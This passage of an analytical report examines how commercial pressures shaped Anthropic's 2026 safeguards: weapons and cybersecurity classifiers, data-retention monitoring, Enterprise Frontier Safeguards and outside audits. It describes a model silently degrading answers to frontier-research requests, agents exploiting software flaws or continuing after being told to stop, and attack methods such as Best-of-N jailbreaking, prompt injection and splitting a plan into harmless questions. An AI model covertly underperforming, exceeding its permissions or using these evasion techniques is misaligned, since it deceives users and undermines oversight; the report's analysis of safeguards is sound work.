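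The protection also depends on which model answers the blocked requests. In June, Fable 5 sent them to Opus 4.8. By August it was sending biology requests to Opus 5, a newer model that Anthropic considers less capable of helping a malicious user than Fable 5. As the fallback models improve, blocked users get better help, and counting fallbacks would not measure that change.

The cybersecurity filters changed more clearly. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, promised 60% fewer false positives in its summary. Further down, it described the same improvement as about 60% fewer interventions per session and attributed part of it to letting the model look for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction came from a change in the rules, not from correcting mistakes. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had classed finding vulnerabilities that other widely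 available models can't easily find as high-risk work that it meant to block. The 5.1 announcement allows the search for vulnerabilities without repeating that distinction.

Anthropic's argument for allowing it was one that security experts have long made: defenders gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw, because they can then fix it. Anthropic still blocks Fable 5.1 from writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), carrying out penetration tests and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities. But it acknowledged in July that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a vulnerability report. Anthropic had outside organisations test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Those tests check whether attackers can reach the tasks that are still blocked, so they can't measure what attackers will do with the tasks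 that Anthropic now permits.

The 5.1 announcement also gives the clearest evidence of a commercial reason for the safeguard changes. Anthropic listed them, along with lower prices and new data-retention terms, as responses to customer feedback. Product announcements are written to please customers, so this one may exaggerate customers' influence, but the timing is consistent with a commercial reason. Anthropic has kept the most sensitive work for people it has vetted. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, it kept the biology and cybersecurity filters and let more organisations apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another way to serve customers without opening the model to everyone, in which defenders receive a finished product, such as a patch or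 a security alert, but never control the model directly.

### What other companies' models allow

Anthropic decides how serious a jailbreak is partly by looking at what attackers could get elsewhere. Its draft severity scale for cybersecurity, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
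- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could discover it

A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide gets the lowest rating, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else had found it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

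Blocking help that is freely available protects hardly anyone, so the rule makes sense, but it also lets a rival lower Anthropic's standards by releasing a capable model with weak filters. Leike expected competitive pressure to come from lost customers, but under this rule it could come through the risk assessment itself, and the company could loosen a filter in good faith. If every developer uses the same rule, each can point to what the others already allow. Anthropic didn't cite a rival's release as its reason for the August or 5.1 changes, though it used GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 to argue that the Amazon report was harmless.

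Other developers also filter for weapons-related content. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and a second one, which uses more compute, runs only when needed. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic. OpenAI's use of a similar system is only weak evidence that such filters make commercial sense, because OpenAI has publicly expressed concern about AI and weapons since at least 2023 and may have added the filters for that reason. Google's part in the severity scale shows that it is interested in ranking jailbreaks, but doesn't show what its own filters block.

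### Defences sold as ordinary security

Businesses that let AI agents read email and web pages worry about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material and the agent obeys them, for example by sending a client's files to a stranger. Customers have good reason to pay for protection, and developers advertise their test results. Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

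A buyer can't learn anything about weapons risk from that result. In the same document, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user, and the model passes the test by keeping to what the user wanted. That doesn't protect anyone when the user is the attacker. Anthropic tests for the two problems separately, using weapons experts and biology tasks for weapons risk and hidden instructions for prompt injection.

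Guardrail products, which are filters that a business buys and puts around whichever model it uses, raise a similar problem. The seller can train them on any list of prohibited content, and most buyers will ask for protection from whatever could embarrass them or get them sued. Weapons requests are so rare that a filter could miss all of them and still classify more than 99.9% of a retailer's traffic correctly. Accuracy on the customer's own traffic is therefore no evidence of protection against catastrophe. A regulator or insurer who cared about weapons would need separate results on weapons requests, including disguised ones.

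Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to catch fraud and scams unless malware or some other cyberattack is involved, though separate classifiers cover some of this. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour, so it doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal it. A retailer that wants to keep its support chatbot's instructions secret would need some other protection. The same general type of jailbreak defence can therefore address both catastrophic risks and everyday product problems, but a particular filter often can't.

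The two uses share a method. A constitution is written in ordinary language, so a company could write one about fraud and train another classifier in the same way. Hobbhahn's hope that commercial tools will transfer to catastrophic risks is plausible here, and tools could also transfer the other way, from weapons to fraud. Each new filter would still need its own examples and testers, and someone willing to pay for them.

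### Protection against copying

Some of Fable 5's classifiers protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. They screen for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic argues that the copy may reach the market without adequate safeguards, so someone Claude refused could get the same help elsewhere. A copy would also let a competitor sell similar abilities for less, so a company would want this safeguard even if copying were safe, and nobody has to persuade it to adopt one.

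Fable 5 launched with a related and much more controversial restriction on requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic had concluded that Claude could speed up rivals whose systems pose similar risks and may have weaker safeguards. Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively, without telling the user, instead of handing them over to Opus. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the developer Simon Willison (2026), quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

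The day after the launch, Anthropic said it would stop hiding the safeguard. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison reproduced the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be narrower and has very few false positives, which had allowed Anthropic to launch sooner. The company now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. The restriction remained, and by Anthropic's own reasoning, making it visible may have made it easier to evade and more likely to catch harmless work. Willison wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

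Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, thought the restriction was aimed at the wrong people. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that the way to slow AI's self-improvement is for the company with the best model to stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else keeps access. Anthropic restricted its customers instead, while its own researchers kept using the model. It could reply that its safeguards are better than those of the developers it wants to slow down. But the classifiers respond only to what a user asks for, so they obstruct a cautious laboratory as readily as a reckless one. The restriction would look much the same if Anthropic's only aim had been to hold back competitors, though this doesn't prove that the safety reason was a pretext, because checking each customer's safeguards would be hard.

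With Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the biology and cybersecurity filters that customers had complained about and strengthened its defences against copying. It gave percentages for the loosened filters but none for how much copying it had prevented or how many legitimate users the new measures would affect. A company that cared only about sales would do this, but so would one that had seen copying become the more urgent danger. Anthropic applied one of the new measures only to new accounts at first because it would break some businesses' custom software.

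## How was misuse monitoring justified, and what did customers take over?

Anthropic justified its broadest misuse monitoring by arguing that some attacks show up only when many requests are examined together. This monitoring required keeping business customers' data, and many customers objected. Anthropic then built a system in which customers can hold the data and investigate the alerts themselves. The system still looks for attacks on outsiders, but stopping them now depends partly on the customer.

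### Abuse that single requests don't reveal

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of such an attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The company's own engineers might ask any one of these questions, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

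Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 out of a million accounts belong to attackers, who all ask the same three questions within a month, and that 2% of innocent accounts also ask each question. A monitor that looks for just one of the questions will flag all 100 attackers and about 20,000 innocent accounts. If it flags only accounts that have asked all three, it will catch the same attackers and about eight innocent accounts. That estimate assumes that innocent users who ask one question are no more likely to ask the others, which is too optimistic, because someone hired to test a company's defences would ask all three. Someone still has to check which of the flagged users had permission.

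Other attacks depend on repetition. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic describes in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, an attacker keeps resubmitting a request with small changes, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. If each version had a 1% chance, 300 variations would produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A provider could notice this by counting refusals, without keeping any text. Counting refusals doesn't help when an attacker splits a plan into harmless-looking questions, because the model answers them all. The monitor then has to compare the content of the questions.

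Zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts and outputs, prevents that comparison. The provider's software can screen a request as it arrives, but it has no record of requests from earlier days. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

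Only some business customers have such contracts. Anthropic offers them for eligible uses of its API, which lets a company's own software call a model, and for some uses of its programming tool Claude Code. It already kept consumers' conversations for safety purposes. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's zero-retention controls also exclude consumer plans, and its API keeps logs for abuse monitoring by default. So the customers that providers could monitor least were mostly organisations with sensitive data and bargaining power.

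### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 30 days, and said it would do the same for later models of similar ability. The rule also applied to customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that the rule overrode existing zero-retention contracts. Customers could keep zero retention by staying with older Claude models.

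Besides Best-of-N jailbreaking, Anthropic said it could detect espionage by governments and campaigns to extort money from organisations by stealing their data only across many requests. Only a small set of approved reviewers could open a retained conversation, and only if automated systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Their software prevented copying, and they couldn't alter the log of what they had opened. Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data.

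Many customers were unhappy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* called the rule "a huge adjustment for enterprises". Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned those professions to consider the rule before processing another sensitive document. A commenter on lebovic's forum post *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that when a coding agent does the work, "all traffic" basically means the company's entire codebase. Microsoft, which sells access to Claude, limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 over the issue, according to a headline in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

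CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy rules. Anthropic described the problem more mildly, saying that many customers, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult" to use models with data retention.

In its risk report of 14 August, quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the June rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, but considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. A company has some reason to advertise its sacrifices in a risk report, but the customers' reactions suggest that this one was real. Anthropic chose to accept an alignment tax, and no business case explains the rule well.

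On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI staff read customers' content. OpenAI noted that some recent deployments of advanced models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, and said its own system was designed to let it keep offering zero retention. OpenAI was using its safeguard to compete with Anthropic's. But the system would also increase monitoring, because OpenAI had not previously run checks across zero-retention customers' interactions.

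### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it said it had worked with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. It can hardly have consulted so many companies in the 13 days after OpenAI's preview, so the work must have started earlier, though the preview may have affected the timing or the terms.

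A customer that uses the full system stores its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations and decides what to do. Wells Fargo said that it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

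Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026) described the public beta, a test version open to eligible organisations, in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The table compares the beta with the June rule.

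| | 30-day rule, June 2026 | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Anthropic, or the cloud company through which the customer uses Claude | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's security staff |
| Can the provider's staff read conversations? | Yes, after an automated flag or at the customer's request | No |
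| Can the data train safety classifiers? | Yes, though not new Claude models | No |
| Who pays | Anthropic employs the reviewers | Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays for cloud storage and its own reviewers |

Customers can choose these options separately. For example, a company might take over storing the data but still let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations. The 30-day rule remains the default.

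Anthropic loosened the retention rule most in the months before the system was ready. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers ordinary zero retention on its Fable models, 18 days after publishing a report that called retention essential. The system's public beta came almost 12 weeks after the offer. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the offer applied to a customer's own internal applications, and the company still screened individual requests and enforced its rules. It could also withdraw the offer in response to misuse, but would have to detect the misuse from single requests.

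An offer limited to regulated firms' internal work is less risky than one open to everyone, since few bank employees are likely to be planning an attack with a pathogen. But according to the announcement of the offer, criminals had stolen enterprise customers' account credentials. A thief using a bank's credentials would have benefited from the bank's exemption.

Anthropic relaxed the rule within two weeks of OpenAI's preview, which fits the theory of the alignment tax. But the customers had begun complaining in June, and their complaints may have been enough on their own to prompt the change.

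### Stolen credentials enter the argument

Anthropic's June examples mostly concerned harm to people other than the customer, and its help page didn't mention criminals using a customer's stolen credentials. By mid-August the company had added this as a reason for monitoring, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Someone who obtains a customer's account or API key can use it to attack the customer's own systems, staff or clients. Anthropic reported that it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across many requests.

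This reason became much more prominent in September. The announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards mentions stolen credentials in its account of recent misuse and says the system looks for signs of them. It also says that customers want protection against cyberattacks and have long monitored their own staff for insider threats. Anthropic was now offering customers a security service, which is much easier to persuade them to accept than a loss of privacy to protect other people.

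The customer's own interest became more prominent after customers had objected, but Anthropic probably didn't invent this reason to sell the new system. The reason was already in the risk report 18 days before the launch, when the company was still defending the unpopular rule. A short help page may also leave out reasons that a company considers important, and Anthropic discussed the threats at more length in a separate technical paper.

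Anthropic says the system also searches for attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, threats few banks would have asked it to monitor, so by that measure the sales pitch didn't narrow the safeguard. The announcement doesn't mention propaganda campaigns or the surveillance of dissidents, which Anthropic's own investigators pursue, but its list isn't meant to be complete.

### What monitoring has caught

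Company threat reports are the main public evidence of what monitoring finds. Anthropic's August 2025 report described North Korean job fraud, ransomware sold as a service, and a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. These are serious crimes, but businesses have long faced extortion and fraud and already spend money on preventing them.

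The next year's report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers a wider range of misuse. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with about 40 pages on influence operations, 37 on cyberattacks, 30 on surveillance, 18 on conventional weapons, 10 on biological misuse and 4 on scams and fraud. These page counts don't show how many cases there were of each kind, and Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases over typical ones. They do show that its investigators were still looking well beyond the abuses that cost its customers money, including at government propaganda accounts, which a retailer would have no reason to pay Anthropic to find.

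One of the cyber cases shows why the investigators want to look across sessions. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic argues in the report that commentators worry too much about AI writing exploits, and that the greater danger is attackers working faster at every stage, against more targets and with fewer people. If so, a filter that blocks only exploit-writing will miss much of the help attackers get from AI.

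Most of this activity does not pose a catastrophic risk. An extortion gang can ruin a company without killing anyone, and a surveillance system can do terrible harm to the people it tracks without causing mass casualties or a loss of human control. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because the same methods could shut down one firm's computers or a region's hospitals.

The biological cases are the most relevant. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This is evidence that monitoring can find work relevant to a catastrophe, but it doesn't establish that the people involved intended one or would have succeeded.

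We can't tell from the threat report whether the June rule worked. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule didn't cover. Anthropic's filters and monitoring may have kept attackers away from Fable 5, or attackers may have gone undetected. The model had also been on sale for only about nine of the 39 weeks the report covers, so there was little time for a case to develop.

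A 30-day window does not catch everything either. Anthropic believes that anyone getting substantial help with a biological weapon would need sustained interaction over weeks, which usually fits in the window. But an attacker who asks one question every five weeks never has two in the window at once. Waiting that long between questions would slow the attacker's project a lot, so the rule would still have done some good.

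### What Anthropic gave up

Under the full version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic loses its reviewers' judgement. Someone who has investigated attacks on many companies can recognise a method from earlier cases, while a bank's analyst sees only what happens at the bank. Expertise matters even more for biology. A security analyst will know what a stolen password looks like, but probably can't tell whether a series of questions about a virus is dangerous. The Safety Case doesn't contain the questions, so the analyst has to find them and, if necessary, consult a biologist.

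The new system also stops Anthropic from using a customer's conversations to refine its classifiers, which it said in June it needed to do. If an attacker discovers a new trick at one company, the classifiers protecting the others won't improve unless the victim volunteers the details. Anthropic can still learn from its own testers and from customers who accept the 30-day rule, but those customers may differ from banks and hospitals in how they use Claude and who attacks them.

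Stored conversations also let Anthropic check for misuse after a period when its filters had been off. For almost a year, contractors hired by Anthropic's vendors to give feedback on its models used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the August risk report. ai.rud.is explained that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic could still search the conversations afterwards because it had kept the transcripts. The search flagged 62 conversations that weren't part of authorised testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

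This was contractors' traffic, which zero retention wouldn't have covered, but the same fault could occur in a system that customers use. If customers held the data, Anthropic could search it only if they had kept it and agreed to cooperate. The Stack reported that customers store the data under their own retention policies. The June rule wouldn't have helped much either, because after 11 months a 30-day archive would contain only the last month of traffic.

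Links between customers may be harder to find too. If a criminal stole keys from three companies and used each for a third of an attack, monitoring the companies separately might produce three weak signals that nobody puts together. Anthropic designed its system to connect activity across sessions and accounts, but didn't say in its announcement whether that includes accounts at different companies. Monitoring is further divided when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, because Amazon or Google operates the safeguards and the data stays in its systems. Support for Microsoft's service was still pending when the beta began.

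### What the new system gained

Customers can judge some alerts better than Anthropic can. A bank knows which employees it hired to test its network by attacking it, so it can quickly clear an alert that would alarm an outsider. Customers also have staff who are trained and cleared to read legal advice or drug-safety reports, which Anthropic's reviewers might lack the permission to see or the background to understand.

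The claim that more customers now have monitoring needs qualifying, because the June rule left nobody unmonitored on Fable 5. Customers who refused retention couldn't use the model, so the benefit depends on what they would have used instead. Suppose 100 companies refused, and half stayed on an older Claude model while half switched to a rival's equally powerful model with weaker monitoring. If all 100 then adopt Fable 5 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the companies that had switched to the rival are now better monitored. The others gain monitoring across requests but have also moved to a more dangerous model, so whether their move makes the world safer depends on how well that monitoring works.

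Some of what customers want from monitoring is also relevant to loss of control. According to Pogorelec, the system can flag AI agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database without permission. OpenAI's example was a system that continues to act after someone tells it to stop. Companies have an immediate commercial reason to catch such behavior, and people could learn from the same alerts how agents evade control. Hobbhahn hoped for this kind of transfer from safety products. It will happen much faster if companies share what they find, which the new arrangement leaves up to them.

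### When the customer is the problem

Customers have good reason to act on an alert when they are the victims. If a thief uses a bank's API key to search the bank's network, the bank will want to know immediately. The bank's interests are less clear if one of its employees uses Claude to break into a competitor. Stopping the employee protects the bank from a scandal, but keeping quiet may do that too. If the bank's managers ordered the break-in, the alert goes to the company committing the crime.

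The same conflict arises in a milder form when a company loses control of an agent. If its coding agent enters another firm's systems through a software flaw, the company will probably want to fix the agent but may be less eager to tell the other firm, which could sue.

Most failures would probably result from routine decisions about which alerts to handle first. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observed, a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. A busy team will deal with the alerts that threaten its employer first. A possible weapons project that uses the company's account but harms nobody inside it may wait, especially if earlier alerts of that kind were false. The safeguard would then cover fewer threats in practice, even though the list of threats it looks for stayed the same.

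Anthropic limits this danger by deciding which organisations are eligible. Its threat report includes commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions, which nobody would trust to investigate themselves. Large banks and hospitals are safer choices because they face regulators and have reputations to protect. Screening helps with dishonest organisations, but it helps less when an intruder has taken control of an honest organisation's cloud account. The intruder might be able to delete the stored conversations, which would be harder if Anthropic held them.

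OpenAI's design gives the provider a larger role in responding to misuse. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, so it doesn't have to rely on customers to stop their own misconduct. A customer who objects can share the conversations as part of an appeal. OpenAI's staff normally can't see the content to check the automated judgement, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for manual review. OpenAI hadn't published the technical details when it previewed the system, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't yet check the system's central privacy claim.

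Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the company learns of the alerts its system sends to customers. If Anthropic does, it could suspend a customer's access when an alert about biological weapons goes unanswered for, say, two days. The customer could then keep its data private but would not be the only one able to respond.

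## How were audits justified, and what do they leave out?

Companies mostly justify certificates as a way to win customers' trust, while developers and outside testers justify examining the most capable models by the danger of catastrophe. Both are called audits, but they examine different things, and buyers learn almost nothing from a certificate about what a model can do. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, examined Anthropic in much more depth in 2026, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication.

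| Audit | Who asks for it | Who pays | What the auditor examines | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Corporate and public buyers | The company seeking the certificate | Policies, responsibilities and records | The company runs the kind of system the standard describes |
| Product certificate tied to insurance, such as AIUC-1 | Buyers and insurers | The company selling the product | A product's controls and test results | The product met the standard when tested, which may help it get cover |
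| Outside test of dangerous capabilities | Governments, and developers under their own policies | Taxpayers or donors, with free access from the developer | What a model can do | The testers didn't find the dangerous ability with the time and tools they had |
| Review of a company's risk claims | Developers, under public pledges | Mostly donors | The company's argument and evidence | The reviewers agree with the company's conclusion |

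### A certificate for the purchasing department

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records with which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. An auditing firm reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the documented policies. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The organisation pays the auditing firm and decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover.

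The standard requires an organisation to consider how its AI could affect society, so a developer could consider bioweapons and loss of control. But each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer might stop a release at the first sign that a model helps with weapons, while another might accept a good deal of such help. Both could pass an audit if they documented their criteria and followed them.

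Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025. On its transparency page, Anthropic lists the certificate among its methods for assessing and reducing "catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks", and describes such certificates as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That description is generous, because the auditor confirms that a framework exists and that staff use it, but not that its thresholds are set at the right level.

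The certificate's main use is commercial, since a bank's purchasing department can accept it in place of some of its own questions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also obtained it for AI services. This fits the alignment windfall theory, which predicts that companies that say much less about catastrophe than Anthropic will adopt the same measure when it helps them sell. But the audit these companies have adopted doesn't require testing any model for a dangerous ability.

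### The insurance argument

*Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, makes a more ambitious proposal that would have insurers demand the audits. The three founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certification and insurance for AI agents, so they stand to profit if readers accept the proposal. They also know the safety field well. Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic, and Dattani was METR's chief operating officer.

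The argument starts with a company that wants to use an AI agent but fears what a mistake would cost. An insurer agrees to cover that loss for a premium, and will charge less if good safeguards make a claim less likely, which gives the company a reason to install them. The insurer can't just take the company's word for the safeguards, so it demands an audit against a written standard. It learns from each claim it pays which safeguards failed, and can tighten the standard. Fire insurance developed in much this way. American insurers paid for testing at Underwriters Laboratories from the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they covered.

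Kvist and colleagues' company built a standard called AIUC-1. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, and it requires repeated technical tests as well as paperwork. The section on society includes help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so the standard still covers catastrophic misuse even though the company sells to business customers. But AIUC-1 applies to products that companies sell, so an auditor who certifies a customer-service agent has no reason to examine what the underlying model's developer is doing with unreleased versions.

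The argument holds only for losses up to a certain size, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit and a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer owns $20 billion and buys a policy with a $50 million limit. Each year it faces a 10% chance of an everyday failure costing $2 million and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion.

| | Everyday failure | Catastrophe |
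|---|---|---|
| Insurer's expected payout per year | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Fall in that payout if a safeguard halves the chance | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected harm the safeguard prevents | $100,000 | $50 million |

If the premium follows the expected payout, the developer gets back the full value of the everyday safeguard but only 0.05% of the value of the catastrophic-risk safeguard. An insurer in this position would pay auditors to look for everyday failures. The developer has a stronger reason to prevent the catastrophe, since halving its chance saves the developer $10 million a year in expected losses of its own. But that reason comes from the threat of ruin, which exists without insurance, and it assumes a court would make the developer pay. The remaining $40 million or so of benefit goes to people outside the contract.

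The 0.1% is also a guess, because no one has a claims record for AI catastrophes like the one insurers have for house fires. Insurers would also struggle with many small losses at once, since a fault in one popular model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. They have no reason to audit a risk they exclude, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought American regulators' permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions.

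Governments can require companies to insure against large accidents. Each American nuclear plant has to carry about $500 million of private cover, and the operators share responsibility for a further pool of roughly $16 billion. They aren't liable beyond that, and Congress decides on any further compensation. A similar rule for AI would give insurers more reason to look for the risk of large accidents, but legislators would have to act on a danger that customers aren't paying to prevent, and a business case was supposed to make that unnecessary.

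### Days to test a model

Capability tests come closest to examining catastrophic danger. Testers try to get a model to plan an attack, explain how to make a weapon, or carry out a long research project on its own. These tests can show that a model has an ability, but they provide much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

METR's tests of Anthropic's recent models show how hard it has become to rule out an ability. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. METR couldn't establish one, and Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

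METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Nobody paid METR for the work. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Readers who see that an independent organisation evaluated the model might not realise how much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

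Testers at other companies have complained about having too little time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to assess new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with the o3 model. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's mostly anonymous sources blamed competition for the shorter testing periods.

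OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation addresses part of the complaint, because a computer can run a thousand attempts overnight. If a model reveals a dangerous ability in one attempt out of 200, a hundred attempts would miss it about 61% of the time, and a thousand would miss it less than 1% of the time. But someone has to think of the right test first, and the GPT-4 tester was describing discoveries that took people weeks.

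The critics also said some tests used earlier versions of a model instead of the one released to customers. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. That may have been true, but outsiders couldn't check it. A late round of training can change how a model behaves, as the GPT-4o update showed that same month.

At other companies, public complaints have been more about reporting than about how long testers had access. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking an international pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. xAI put Grok 4 on sale in July 2025 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous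 capabilities, and xAI published a report in August. So a company can run the tests without making the results available to the public when it decides whether to release a model.

These cases fit the idea of a time-to-deployment tax, since an outside test brings in no sales by itself. They show that developers control how long testers get, though they don't prove that shorter testing let a dangerous model through. A developer could therefore shorten the test and still announce that its model was "tested by independent experts." Customers would have no way to notice this substitution.

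### Checking the company's own argument

Developers now find it hard to rule out dangers with capability tests, so they also write long arguments that their models are safe enough and ask outsiders to check those arguments. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's. For a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

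In a highly critical review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI doing AI research. The report had drawn on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, but the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR studies had found that people judge such things badly. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research a lot well before it could do all of it alone.

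*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for inviting this kind of scrutiny. The company said that more powerful models required harder risk assessments, and that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious users. It therefore wanted evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also cited a White House accord in which companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The explanation doesn't mention customers. A statement on a company's website is weak evidence of its motives, but METR went on to examine things no bank would have asked it to, which fits the stated reasons.

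### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest review, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for loss of control because a developer whose models improve their successors may have less and less time to find problems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

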